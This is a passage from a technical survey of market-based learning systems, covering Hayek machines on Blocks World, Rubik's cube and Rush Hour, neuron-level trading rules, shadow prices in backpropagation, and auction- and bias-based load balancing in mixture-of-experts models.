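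The gap is huge, but the comparison with temporal-difference learning was uneven. The neural network received only the top five blocks of each stack as input, while Hayek3's programs could examine any block. The network also had to evaluate positions after every move, whereas a Hayek3 unit could make a series of moves before the result was evaluated. Baum and Durdanovic thought this difference was critical. In another test, they used Hayek3's own language to evolve functions that evaluated positions after a single move, and these too solved only problems of fewer than ten blocks.

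Genetic programming is the fairer comparison because it used the same language, but its single program had to contain the whole solution, while Hayek3 could spread the solution over a thousand units. The experiments are therefore good evidence for dividing a problem among many small programs that each make several moves, but weaker evidence for using a market to divide the credit among them. To test the market itself, Baum and Durdanovic would have had to train a similar population of programs with another method of credit assignment, such as ordinary temporal-difference updates of the bids.

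The market can also be compared with planning programs, which search for a solution to one problem at a time. In 1998 the best of them solved an 80-block problem in 5 minutes and a 100-block problem in 11. Its problems were simpler than the market's, because all the blocks started out on the table, but it needed no training.

### Rubik's cube and Rush Hour

On Rubik's cube, Hayek3 made progress for a few days and then stopped improving. In one set of runs, it got a reward only for restoring the cube completely, and training started with cubes one turn from the solution. It learned to restore 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. In other runs, it faced thoroughly scrambled cubes and got a reward for partial progress. It learned to put about 10 of the small cubes in place, or one complete layer and part of the next. As more of the cube is in place,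 each further improvement takes a longer sequence of moves, because the moves must leave the rest undisturbed. Random mutation rarely finds such a sequence.

Rush Hour comes with 40 puzzles. Training began with most of the cars removed, and the system put them back as it improved. Hayek3 was allowed a limited number of moves, such as 235 on the puzzle in the table of bids above, which took random search 13,532 moves on average. Across all its runs, it solved 15 of the 40 complete puzzles, but never more than nine in a single run. Genetic programming with the same instructions solved none, even when Baum and Durdanovic trained it on the first puzzle alone. But both methods had useful instructions built in, including one that finds the car blocking another car's path.

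The Rubik's cube and Rush Hour runs also included units that wrote other units. These creators replaced pieces of code in existing units and, instead of bidding, received a share of the profits of the units they produced. If a creator had modified someone else's code, it had to split this income with the owners of the original, a kind of copyright. To find out whether the creators had learned anything, Baum and Durdanovic ran a version for Blocks World that replaced each creator's work with a random mutation. The version with real creators performed 30% to 50% better after a week. But the creators used so much computing time that the system did no better than the simple one without them.

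### A market with one bit of memory

In all these puzzles the player can see everything that matters, but in many other tasks the right action depends on something no longer visible. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, tested whether a Hayek machine could learn to remember.

They began by rebuilding Hayek4 with some changes. Each unit had a single rule, the reward was 100 for every problem size, and a temporal-difference update helped the bids settle. They first gave the system the five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution to Blocks World. With these rules, the system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. Progress was much slower when the system could also create new units. The system set each new unit's first bid just above the highest existing one, so the new unit always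 won its first auction, which probably disrupted the good rules. When it started with no rules, the system usually got stuck at about five blocks and never found the five rules.

This was an inexact replication. For example, it used a fixed reward, whereas the original gave larger rewards for larger problems. It therefore doesn't show that the original result was wrong, but it does show that the method was fragile. Kwee and colleagues wrote that several settings needed tuning and that keeping the system stable "still seems to remain an art".

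Kwee and colleagues tested memory on a version of Woods101, one of the mazes that XCS could not solve. A simulated animal starts on the left or the right and has to reach food in the middle. It senses only the four squares next to it. One square on the left has the same surroundings as one on the right, but the animal must go east from the left-hand square and west from the right-hand one. The researchers added a single bit of memory, which units could read as part of their surroundings and set to 0 or 1 as an action.

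After about 1,000 attempts, the system had learned to reach the food from both sides. It set the bit to 0 before the ambiguous square on the left and to 1 before the one on the right, and a different unit then took over in each case. The population first grew to 1,000 units or more, then shrank to eight, whose bids all settled at 100, the full reward.

A unit that sets the bit gets no reward from the maze. It makes money by selling the world to a unit that can now choose correctly, so the market had assigned credit for remembering. The solution was slightly wasteful, though. If the animal started on the left with the bit at 0, one unit changed it to 1, another moved north, and a third changed it back to 0. The only unit that could move north from the start required a 1, although the bit made no difference there. The market did little to remove the extra steps because it did not discount later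 rewards.

### Why the work stopped

Kwee and colleagues called the approach promising, but their paper was the last major step for a long time. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's history, the next development of the Hayek machine is a 2020 version with Vickrey auctions. The block-stacking result attracted some outside attention. *Learning in Worlds with Objects*, for example, cites it as work on learning truly general stacking behaviour.

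The published results suggest practical reasons for the gap. A single run took at least a day and often a week, and results varied so much between runs that Baum and Durdanovic could do little tuning. A skilled outside group then failed to reproduce the best result.

The search for new programs was probably the deeper problem. The market could select a useful unit once it existed, but new units came from random changes to code. Baum and Durdanovic found that Hayek3 could build very complex programs as long as each piece was short, and that it stopped improving when the next useful piece was too long to find by chance. More powerful languages did not remove this obstacle, since Hayek4 also got stuck on Rubik's cube. Creator units were meant to improve the search, but they brought no net benefit. Language models are a natural replacement for random mutation because they can write long pieces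 of working code. *Economy of Minds* returned to Baum's design with language models as the units.

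## Can single neurons act as traders?

A neural network's neurons and connections stay in place, and learning only adjusts the strength, or weight, of each connection, so the network does not have to search for new programs as Baum's market did. Since 1989, several researchers have designed networks in which single neurons or connections compete for something like payment.

Most people who modeled neurons as traders wanted to explain how a brain could learn without backpropagation. Chung (2020), in *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, lists the usual objections to backpropagation as a theory of the brain. A neuron would need information from beyond its own inputs and output, and it would have to retain its earlier activity until the error arrived. It would also need return connections that match its forward connections in strength, which biologists have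 not observed. Hidden neurons, which sit between input and output, are hard to train without backpropagation because they get no direct feedback from the outside world. In a market, they could learn from what other neurons pay for their signals.

### Connection strength as money

In Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade, published in 1989, a connection's weight is both its money and its bid. The neurons are divided into small fixed groups, and at each time step only the neuron with the largest total input in its group can fire. A connection adds its weight to this total only if the neuron at its start fired one step earlier.

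Payments follow three rules:

1. Each connection that helped a winning neuron to fire gives up a small fraction λ of its contribution.
2. This weight goes to the connections that fed the sending neuron one step earlier, in proportion to their contributions.
3. When the output is right, the environment adds a fraction η of the contribution to each connection that leads to the correct output neuron.

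Let wᵢⱼ be the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, cᵢⱼ its contribution and netⱼ the total contribution to j. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, gives the change in weight when j is active as

Δwᵢⱼ(t) = −λcᵢⱼ(t) + [cᵢⱼ(t−1) / netⱼ(t−1)] × Σₖ λcⱼₖ(t) + ηcᵢⱼ(t)

The sum covers the active neurons k that receive input from j, and the last term applies only when there is a reward. Suppose λ is 0.005 and a hidden neuron's outgoing connections contribute 1.2 and 0.8 to two winners. These connections pay 0.5% of their combined contribution of 2, or 0.01. The hidden neuron's incoming connections share that payment in proportion to their own contributions, so if the two contributed 1.5 and 0.5, they receive 0.0075 and 0.0025.

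These payments conserve weight, as in Schmidhuber's 1987 economy. New weight enters only as reward, and weight leaves at the input neurons, which have no incoming connections to pay. The system settles when every connection earns back at the next step what it just paid. Each payment then serves as a prediction of income, as in temporal-difference learning. But Schmidhuber thought it unlikely that the rule followed the gradient of any sensible measure of overall error.

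### What the neural bucket brigade learned

Schmidhuber's main test was XOR, in which the network has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It is a classic test because a network whose output neurons simply add up their inputs needs hidden neurons to solve it. In a harder test, each of eight input neurons had to switch on the matching output neuron through a narrow hidden layer. This layer had three pairs of neurons with one active neuron per pair, which allowed exactly eight states, so the network had to use all of them. Schmidhuber made this task easier by rewarding connections to the correct output neuron even when it did not fire.

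The table shows how many presentations of each pattern the network needed. For XOR, a stable solution meant 100 correct answers in a row while training continued.

| Task and hidden layer | First solution | Stable solution |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, one group of three | 155 | 674 |
| XOR, one group of two | 160 | never |
| XOR, two pairs, no direct path to the output | 263 (8 of 10 runs) | 911 (8 of 10 runs) |
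| Eight patterns, three pairs | 1,364 | never |
| Eight patterns, four pairs | not reported | 2,460 |

Two other tasks involved time. A network with five light sensors learned to tell whether a point of light was moving left or right. It succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, after an average of 223 training cycles for each direction. Another network learned in fewer than 30 time steps to switch two outputs on alternately, but it did so reliably only if the trainer replaced its outputs with the correct ones before each step.

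Many solutions stopped working with further training. Schmidhuber traced this to neurons in the same group that had almost equal total inputs. A neuron's weights don't change when it loses a competition, so a small gain on one pattern could later make it win on another pattern where it should have lost.

The settings probably made the margins small. In all the experiments, λ and η were both 0.005. In the XOR network, the reward therefore refunded exactly what a connection to the correct output had paid, so these connections could not grow stronger. A connection to the wrong output lost 0.5% of its weight with each mistake, and would still have 61% after 100 mistakes.

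Schmidhuber's own comparison favoured backpropagation. Learning times for XOR were of the same order of magnitude, but backpropagation was about ten times faster on the harder encoding tasks. Those tasks are more informative, since XOR has only four patterns.

A recent replication gave weaker results. cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026) is an open-source collection of 58 experiments, mostly from Schmidhuber's papers, rebuilt to run on a laptop. In its *nbb-xor* experiment, 19 of 20 runs solved XOR within 5,000 presentations, but they needed 3,012 on average, against 619 in the original. In one solved network, the weights into the hidden layer had fallen from about 1 to 0.033 or less, and one hidden neuron's preference for the right output depended on a weight difference of about 0.000009. This fits Schmidhuber's explanation of the instability.

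Results were worse on the moving-light task, where cybertronai's *nbb-moving-light* succeeded in only 9 of 30 runs, even though success required just five perfect tests in a row. The collection lists this as a successful reproduction because the mean learning time of the successful runs was again 223, but the drop in the success rate from 90% to 30% matters more. The original rule may work better than this version, because the programmers had to reconstruct part of the formula from a faulty web transcription and broke ties between neurons in a fixed way.

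### Payment that travels back along the axon

A neuron sends its signals down a long fibre called the axon. For a market to work in a real brain, payment would have to travel the other way. *Stability of the fittest* (Harris, 2008) proposes that it does. In this hypothesis, many neurons' input synapses, the junctions where they receive signals from other neurons, change temporarily during learning, which alters when the neurons fire. If a neuron's new firing leads its targets to strengthen their connections with it, a chemical signal passes back along the axon and makes the recent changes permanent. Otherwise the changes fade.

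In 2014 Lewis and Harris developed this idea into a theory called the neural marketplace, which they compared to how supply networks form in a free-market economy. In their theory, neurons compete to supply their targets with useful information, and signals sent back along the axon serve as payment. Their evidence comes partly from the developing nervous system, where neurons compete for such signals and the losers die. They also cite experiments in which changes at a neuron's output synapses affected its inputs.

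One proposal is that neurotrophins, proteins that help neurons survive and grow, could carry the payment in adults. An axon can take them up from its target and transport them back to the cell body. The evidence for this backward signal is much stronger than the evidence that it acts as a price. A brain could use the same proteins to keep neurons healthy without comparing how useful those neurons are.

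Lewis and Harris's model has a few "consumer" neurons, which receive fast and explicit error signals, and many "producer" neurons, which don't. A producer's worth is the amount by which the network's loss, its measure of error, would rise if that producer fell silent. In the linear case this definition leads to a simple price. Let a consumer's output be the weighted sum of its inputs

y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

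where xᵢ is the activity of producer i, and let the loss be half the average squared error. Silencing producer i adds wᵢxᵢ to the error. If the consumer has already adjusted its weights to minimise the loss, its remaining error is uncorrelated with xᵢ, and the algebra reduces to

worth of i = ½ wᵢ² × average of xᵢ²

The consumer can therefore estimate a producer's worth from the strength of their connection and the producer's typical activity, without any information about how the producer works or where its inputs come from. Because that worth is an average over many occasions, a slow chemical signal can carry it.

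This price also falls in a glut. If two identical producers share a job that one could do, each has half the weight and a quarter of the worth, so together they earn half as much as one would alone. A producer can gain by supplying something the others do not.

But the worth is only a score and doesn't show which input synapses a producer should change. Producers have to find useful changes by trial and error, which Lewis and Harris describe as a parallel search over many cells. They checked their approximations and demonstrated the learning rule in simulations. The theory still depends on consumers getting precise error signals from somewhere, so it explains how learning could spread through a network more than how the first errors arise.

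### Traders inside the neuron

In *Cortical prediction markets*, Balduzzi (2014) models the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a prediction market in which neurons trade, and synapses trade within each neuron. Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if some event occurs, and prices come to reflect what the traders expect.

A neuron in this model fires when its total input exceeds a threshold. Each synapse pays to hold its weight *w*, and in one version the cost is *w*²/(2κ), where a larger κ makes weight cheaper. When the neuron fires, it in effect bets on the payoff μ that follows, which can be positive or negative. Each synapse that was active receives μ*w*. If *m* is the average payoff from occasions when the synapse and its neuron are both active, counting all other occasions as zero, the synapse's expected profit is

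*mw* − *w*²/(2κ)

This profit is highest when *w* = κ*m*. If κ is 1 and *m* is 0.3, a weight of 0.3 yields a profit of 0.045, while a weight of 0.5 yields only 0.025. The most profitable weight is therefore an accurate record of the synapse's expected payoff. A payment scheme that makes honest reporting the most profitable choice is called a proper scoring rule. Balduzzi's main theorem is that simplified versions of standard models of synaptic learning have this property.

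The theorem assumes that raising a weight slightly will not make the neuron fire in new situations with very bad payoffs. Even then, the weights may be only locally optimal. A neuron changes its weights only when it fires, so it may never start firing in other situations where firing would bring a high payoff. The three-unit market had the same problem when a good unit never got to act.

For the market between neurons, Balduzzi defines a neuron's usefulness as the sum of its connection weights to the neurons that fire with it. If the synapses are honest, this sum equals those neurons' expected payoff from its signal. A neuron has no access to these weights, so it uses signals from separate feedback connections instead. Balduzzi compares this to musicians, who earn money from sales that are recorded, not from every copy in circulation. The feedback is an accurate substitute only if the neuron's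 own inputs are a good guide to the payoffs of the neurons that receive its signal.

Balduzzi tested the idea on two simple visual tasks. In one, a "tracker" with a 20 × 20 grid of sensors had to anticipate the path of a moving target. In the other, a "foveator" had to move the centre of an artificial retina towards an object. Only the output neurons received rewards, and the middle layers learned from feedback. In the control runs, only the output neurons learned.

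| Network | Accuracy | Correct responses per 1,000 time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker, output layer learns | 95% | 243 |
| Tracker, all layers learn | 98% | 672 |
| Foveator, output layer learns | 93% | 80 |
| Foveator, all layers learn | 95% | 207 |

The feedback added little accuracy, because random middle layers were already almost good enough, but the networks responded correctly more than two and a half times as often. The average feedback weights also closely matched the forward weights, as the theory requires. These results show that, in an easy task, hidden neurons can estimate their usefulness from feedback. Balduzzi did not aim to compete with the best methods of the time and reported no comparison with backpropagation.

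### Neurons as selfish learners

Neurons can also learn as separate agents without paying each other. An older rule, REINFORCE, treats every neuron as a reinforcement learner that acts partly at random. All neurons receive the same reward, and after a high reward each becomes more likely to repeat what it did. On average these changes follow the gradient of the reward, but they are very noisy. If 100 neurons contribute equally and independently to a result, each accounts for only 1% of the variation in the reward, and the rest is noise in that neuron's learning signal.

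Chung instead gave each hidden neuron its own reward, based on the latest changes in its outgoing weights. The reward is the sum of *v*Δ*v* over all outgoing connections, where *v* is a connection's weight and Δ*v* is its latest change. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52, it adds 0.01 to the reward. A change from −0.50 to −0.52 adds the same amount, because a signal that reliably inhibits another neuron is just as useful. The output neuron still learns from the real reward.

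Chung called this method Weight Maximization because each hidden neuron in effect learns to increase the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The neural marketplace produces nearly the same price in the linear case, where a producer's worth is proportional to its squared weight.

Chung proved that the method approximately follows the gradient of the reward. The approximation error grows with the square of the outgoing weights, so the more influential a neuron becomes, the less its reward matches the network's. Chung's remedy is weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. The decay also makes weight scarce, so neurons have to compete for it.

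Chung tested the method on a small logic task and three standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a moving cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. It learned much faster than REINFORCE and slightly slower than backpropagation. Of the neuron-level rules covered here, it came closest to matching backpropagation in a direct comparison, but it is also the least like a market, because rewarding one neuron takes nothing from the others except through the general shrinking of weights.

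In *Giving Up Control Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ott (2020) went further and made each neuron a separate agent that chose at every step whether to fire. Besides the reward for the task, a neuron could earn local rewards for firing, for helping to keep the share of active neurons at a set level, and for correctly predicting which neurons would fire next. It was penalized for being always active or always silent. The task was again to balance a pole, and the table gives the average number of attempts the network needed to reach a set standard. Ott stopped each run after 20,000 attempts.

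| Rewards | One layer | Two layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 7,691 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Task and local rewards | 1,480 | 1,910 | 4,824 |
| Local rewards first, then all | 1,275 | 3,718 | 4,419 |

With the task reward alone, the deeper networks never reached the standard. The local rewards clearly helped, but Ott designed them by hand, and the neurons did not pay each other. The experiment therefore supports giving neurons more informative rewards, but provides little evidence about trade. The method also still used gradients, because each "neuron" was itself a deep neural network trained with them. Ott called the results "very preliminary" and did not compare them with an ordinary network.

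### How far behind backpropagation?

For each training example, backpropagation calculates how much the loss would change if a given hidden neuron's output rose slightly. This number is a kind of price, but it has a sign, so it shows which way the neuron's output should move. Backpropagation calculates it from the errors of later neurons, the weights that lead to them and a stored record of the network's activity.

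In the neural bucket brigade, a connection uses only its own weight, its last two contributions and the totals at the neurons it joins, however long the task lasts. In the neural marketplace, a producer can work with only a single slow signal. Such payments don't indicate the direction of improvement, so the network has to find improvements by trial and error. Weight Maximization follows the gradient more closely, but like backpropagation it has to work backwards from the output, and it takes about as much computation. In Chung's extended version, neurons keep a fading trace of recent activity, so they don't have to wait for this backward pass.

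No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 shows a market of neurons matching gradient training on a modern task. The published tests cover only small control problems and networks of at most hundreds of neurons, so nobody knows how the noise would grow in a network with millions.

Other methods that avoid passing errors between layers give some idea of the difficulty. *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (2024) describes a network, without a market, in which every layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. With four layers of 2,000 outputs each, it correctly classified 98.74% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test, but only 57.25% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Networks trained with backpropagation have long exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10, but part of that gap comes from their design. The best ones have layers built specially for images,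 and simpler networks do poorly on these photographs even with backpropagation.

The remaining practical argument for local payments is that they could reduce data movement, which often takes more time or energy than arithmetic on modern chips. Backpropagation has to fetch the network's stored activity to calculate its corrections. A rule that uses only recent, local information could avoid much of this traffic. cybertronai rebuilt the old experiments partly to test this idea, but had not yet measured data movement when it completed the collection in May 2026.

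## Do ordinary neural networks already contain prices?

Backpropagation calculates what economists call a shadow price for each neuron in a network. A shadow price is the gain in the final objective from one more unit of an intermediate good. Every network trained with backpropagation therefore has prices in this sense, although its parts never bid, pay or hold money. Many large language models also use a price-like number to divide work among parallel parts of a layer.

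### Layers as firms

Imagine each layer of a network as a firm that buys the previous layer's output and turns it into new goods. A consumer buys the last firm's output. Let qᵢ be the quantity that firm i produces, fᵢ its production function and U the value the consumer places on the final good. In ordinary training, where the aim is to reduce a loss, U is the loss with its sign reversed. Each firm has to obey its own technology:

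qᵢ = fᵢ(qᵢ₋₁)

Lagrange's method for problems with constraints multiplies each constraint by a number, here pᵢ, and adds it to the objective:

L = U(qₙ) + Σᵢ pᵢ [fᵢ(qᵢ₋₁) − qᵢ]

The brackets are all zero when the firms obey their technology, so L then equals U. The multiplier pᵢ is the shadow price of good i, and it shows how fast U would rise if a little more of that good appeared from nowhere. To find the prices, set the derivative of L with respect to each quantity to zero. This gives one formula for the final good and another for every earlier good:

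pₙ = U′(qₙ)

pᵢ = pᵢ₊₁ × fᵢ₊₁′(qᵢ)

So a little more of one good is worth the extra amount of the next good it yields, times the next good's price. Backpropagation uses this chain-rule step to move from each layer to the one before it. In a real layer, pᵢ is a list with one price per neuron, and the derivative is a table of how each output depends on each input, but the rule is otherwise the same.

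The prices also show each firm how to improve. Firm i's profit is

profit = pᵢqᵢ − pᵢ₋₁qᵢ₋₁

If prices stay fixed and the firm slightly raises one of its weights, w, its profit and the consumer's value U both change at the rate pᵢ × ∂fᵢ/∂w. A firm that moves its weights in the direction that raises its profit fastest therefore makes the same change as a step of gradient training.

### A chain of two firms

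Suppose a network starts with x = 1 and computes y = 2x and then z = 3y, and the consumer values each unit of z at 1. One more unit of y makes three more units of z, so the price of y is 3. One more unit of x makes two more units of y, so the price of x is 6.

| Good | Quantity | Price | Quantity × price |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| z | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The firm that makes y buys one unit of x for 6 and sells two units of y for 6, so it breaks even. If it raises its weight from 2 to 2.01 while prices stay the same, it earns an extra 0.03, or 3 per unit of weight. The final output also rises by 0.03, from 6 to 6.03. The firm that makes z gains 2 for each unit it adds to its weight of 3, because it processes two units of y. Neither firm needs to know the other's technology. The extra profit lasts only until prices adjust, when x costs 6.03 and the firm that makes y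 breaks even again.

In Holland's bucket brigade, the bids would settle at the numbers in the last column, because each unit would end up paying 6 for everything it received. Such a bid is a price for the whole intermediate product, whereas backpropagation calculates the value of a little more of it. Dividing the bid by the quantity gives the right price in this chain only because both production functions are proportional. If a firm instead has 4 units of x and makes √x units of a good that sells for 1, its input is worth 2 in total, or 0.5 per unit, but a little more x would add only 0.25 per unit. Adjusting the layers that supply x correctly requires the second figure.

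### From plastic boxes to neurons

Wentworth (2018), in *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, reached the same formulas starting from economics. In his example, one company makes ethylene from natural gas, another makes polyethylene from ethylene, and a third moulds polyethylene into tupperware. The third company's profit is the value of its tupperware minus the cost of its polyethylene, so it buys polyethylene until a little more would add only as much revenue as it costs. At that point, the price of polyethylene equals the price of tupperware times the derivative of the company's production function. The same reasoning then gives the price of ethylene, followed by the price of natural gas. Wentworth compared these formulas with a program that differentiates a three-line calculation in reverse order, and they matched line by line.

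The argument assumes that each company is too small to affect prices and that the market has reached equilibrium. Even then, prices are set strictly backwards from the end of the chain only if the final price never changes. Otherwise a shortage of gas can raise the price of tupperware too. Away from equilibrium, Wentworth wrote, the market behaves like "an unusual variant of gradient descent", but he did not work out which variant. The companies choose only how much to buy and never improve their technology, so the example shows how a market could calculate gradients but not how it could learn from them.

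The comparison becomes harder when a good has several buyers. If two factories share a tonne of steel, their shares add up to one tonne, and both pay the same price per kilogram. But when a neuron sends a signal to ten others, each receives the whole signal, so backpropagation adds up what the signal is worth to all ten. A neuron's output is like a radio broadcast, since one listener's use leaves no less for the rest. Ordinary markets price such goods badly, because every listener gains by letting the others pay. Treating a whole layer as one firm hides the problem, since the layer's output then has a single buyer.

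### An island economy that learns a little

Gernhardt and Persson (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Neural and Production Networks*, also linked firms and neurons, but in their model prices carry the network's signals forward instead of carrying gradients back.

Each of their producers has a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

Y = A × x₁^α₁ × x₂^α₂ × …

Here Y is the output, the x's are quantities of inputs, and A and the α's describe the technology. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the logarithm of a profit-maximising producer's output is a weighted sum of the logarithms of its input prices, plus a constant, just as a neuron adds up weighted signals. Gernhardt and Persson also assume that the output sells for 1/(1 + Y). The logarithm of this price is a smooth curve of a kind that many artificial neurons use, so the producer as a whole behaves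 like a standard neuron.

One restriction is that all the weights are negative, because a producer always makes less when its inputs cost more. Such producers cannot turn a high signal into a low one. To remove this limit, Gernhardt and Persson designed a producer that switches between two products, and showed that a network with such producers could in principle compute any logical function.

They left this producer out of their learning experiment, which simulated an island called Islandia that imports steel and brass and exports clockwork chess players. Its 33 producers form four layers of eight, plus one final producer. Each producer guesses what price its goods will fetch, decides how much to make and later sees the actual price. It then takes one small gradient step on its α's to reduce its own production error. The task was to make more chess players in months when demand would be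 above normal. Demand depended on how much steel and brass had arrived.

The economy trained for 600 rounds on each of six patterns of demand. These are the average accuracies over 20 runs:

| Pattern | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 76.9% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 79.1% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| 6 | 49.1% | 54.0% |

Accuracy rose on every pattern, so prices carried some useful information. But on patterns 5 and 6, the trained economy was only slightly better than a coin toss, and on pattern 1 it was worse. Pattern 1 required higher output when materials were scarcer, which the production functions made difficult. Gernhardt and Persson say that the economy does "very poorly" by the standards of neural networks. Price changes spread by only one layer per period, so producers deep in the chain adjusted to information several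 periods old. Each producer also corrected its own error rather than its share of the island's error, which backpropagation would have calculated.

Islandia does not test learning through wealth, because its producers improved by gradient descent and none of them went bankrupt or gained influence by becoming rich.

### Deep and wide markets

The chain of two firms has the same structure as the deep market of Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, in which each unit buys the whole state from the unit before it. Their wide market is closer to a layer with many neurons. It treats the state as a bundle of goods and works as follows:

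1. Each unit gives its valuation for every possible bundle, up to the limit of its wealth.
2. A separate procedure finds a price for each good and divides the goods among the units. It has to allocate everything, and at the prices it sets, each unit must receive the bundle that gives it the most value after payment.
3. The units pay the previous owners. Each unit then transforms only the goods it owns and collects any reward they bring.
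4. The new state is the sum of what all the units hold.

A unit that can predict the prices of its products can use the chain rule to decide what to offer for its inputs. Suppose one more kilogram of ore would let it make 0.6 kg more iron, which sells for 5 per kilogram, and 0.2 kg more gravel, which sells for 1 per kilogram. It should offer up to 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2 for that kilogram of ore. If every unit does this and the pattern of trade stays fixed, consumers' bids pass back through the market just as gradients pass back through a network.

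Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that the calculation in step 2 is often intractable, partly because some goods are useful only in combination. Ownership is also unclear when units can see only part of the state, because what looks like a single good to its buyer may include parts the buyer can't see.

Their 2025 paper also proves that a deep market can reproduce a standard neural network's forward pass, the calculation that turns its input into an output. In the proof, every possible setting of a layer's weights has a unit that applies those weights. The designer gives wealth only to the units whose weights match the network's layers. These units act in order and produce the same output as the network.

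This result concerns only what a market can represent. The construction starts with the right units already rich, so it does not show that trading would ever make them rich. Finding those units would be very hard, since even a layer with only ten weights, each limited to ten values, would have ten billion candidate units. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that a market would have to keep many more units in memory than the network it imitates. They suggest hybrids, such as a system that normally trains by backpropagation and uses a market only when changing the network's structure seems worthwhile, or a market whose units each learn their own weights by backpropagation.

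They still see advantages in markets. A standard network takes the same number of steps for every input, while a market could use longer chains of units for harder problems. A trader could also profit by improving any part of the system, including its learning rules. They connect this to complete feedback, an idea in alignment research.

### Gradients without wealth

The link between prices and gradients is exact, but it restates gradient descent in economic terms and doesn't provide a new way to learn. The derivation works for any calculation built from differentiable steps, including a weather forecast, so it isn't evidence that neural networks are especially like markets. It also leaves out most of an internal market, including rival firms and auctions. Each layer has one supplier and one customer, so a firm pursuing profit could refuse to pay the calculated price, but the derivation assumes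 that firms accept it.

The firms in the derivation also use the derivatives of their own production functions, whereas a unit that learns only from its wealth has to find improvements by trial and error. If a unit with a million weights tries small random changes and keeps those that raise its profits, each improvement is typically about a thousandth of the gain from a gradient step of the same size, because a random change is almost unrelated to the best one. A backward pass finds the best direction for all million weights with roughly twice the computation of a forward pass. The equivalence therefore gives no reason to expect units trained by wealth alone to learn as fast as units trained with gradients.

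A shadow price shows what a little more of an existing good is worth, but not whether a completely different program should replace the one making it. An auction can compare the two programs directly.

Prices can also determine where work should go. A firm that can divide its output among several customers should send more to those who pay the higher price until all its customers pay the same. An ordinary layer involves no such choice, because each neuron's signal goes to every neuron in the next layer. In some large models, however, parts of a layer compete for a limited number of places.

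### A price for space in an expert

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model in *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it sends each token to 16 of 896 experts and so uses only 104 billion parameters per token.

Without some control, the router tends to overuse a few experts. Hernanz (2026) explains in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* that these experts then train on more data and attract still more tokens. Overload also slows training, because the experts are spread over many chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. The traditional remedy is a balance loss, which penalizes uneven use, but its gradients can also push the router away from the choices that best predict the text.

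A price can deal with the shortage of space directly. Suppose the router gives token i a score γᵢₖ for expert k. If there are T tokens and E experts, and each token goes to K experts, each expert's fair share is KT/E tokens. The task is to find the assignment with the highest total score in which every expert gets exactly its fair share. Each expert's limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of a place in that expert. Each token then goes to the K experts with the highest score minus price.

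For example, let four tokens choose between experts A and B, which have room for two tokens each:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All four tokens score higher in A than in B. If a place in A costs 0.4 more than a place in B, tokens 2 and 3 switch to B while tokens 1 and 4 stay. The total score falls from 3.0 to 2.6, but every other balanced assignment scores lower. Any price difference between 0.3 and 0.5 gives the same result.

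### Experts that bid for tokens

*BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) solves this assignment problem for each batch of training data with an auction algorithm by the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas. Here the experts bid for tokens. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and its three highest scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. For each of its top two tokens, it bids the difference between that token's score and the third score, plus a tiny increment, so about 0.5 and 0.3. The highest bidder for a token holds it for the moment, and the token's price rises by the winning bid. The other experts then recalculate which tokens are worth having at the new prices and bid again. The auction ends when every token has a bidder. If that hasn't happened after 100 rounds, the program switches to a simpler method.

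Lewis and colleagues trained models on 128 graphics processors for about two and a half days each. They measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. Their model reached a lower perplexity than one built on the Switch design, which used a balance loss, and about the same as an older design that sends each token to two experts. It was also faster:

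| Model | Tokens per second in training |
|---|---|
| One network without experts | 600,000 |
| BASE | 545,000 |
| Switch | 469,000 |
| Two experts per token | 292,000 |

The speed is weak evidence for the auction, because the BASE model had a single large expert layer, while the other two had expert layers throughout and so spent more time moving data between chips. A fairer test gave BASE and the two-expert design one large expert layer each, and BASE did better. After training, Lewis and colleagues sent each token to its highest-scoring expert instead of using the auction, because balancing a whole passage would let later words influence how the model handled earlier ones. The loads were less even than in models trained with a balance loss, but still reasonably balanced.

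### DeepSeek's bias

Running an auction in every layer for every batch takes time. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced it with a much cheaper rule, which the Chinese company DeepSeek went on to use in its large models. Each expert has a bias, bₖ, that the router adds to its score when choosing experts. After each batch, the bias changes by a small fixed amount u, usually 0.001:

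bₖ ← bₖ + u if expert k received less than its fair share

bₖ ← bₖ − u if expert k received more than its fair share

The bias is a price with its sign reversed, because it falls when an expert is in high demand, making the router less likely to pick that expert. It affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their answers receive. Economists have long used a similar process, called tâtonnement, to describe how markets might find equilibrium. In this process, prices rise where demand exceeds supply and fall where demand is below supply.

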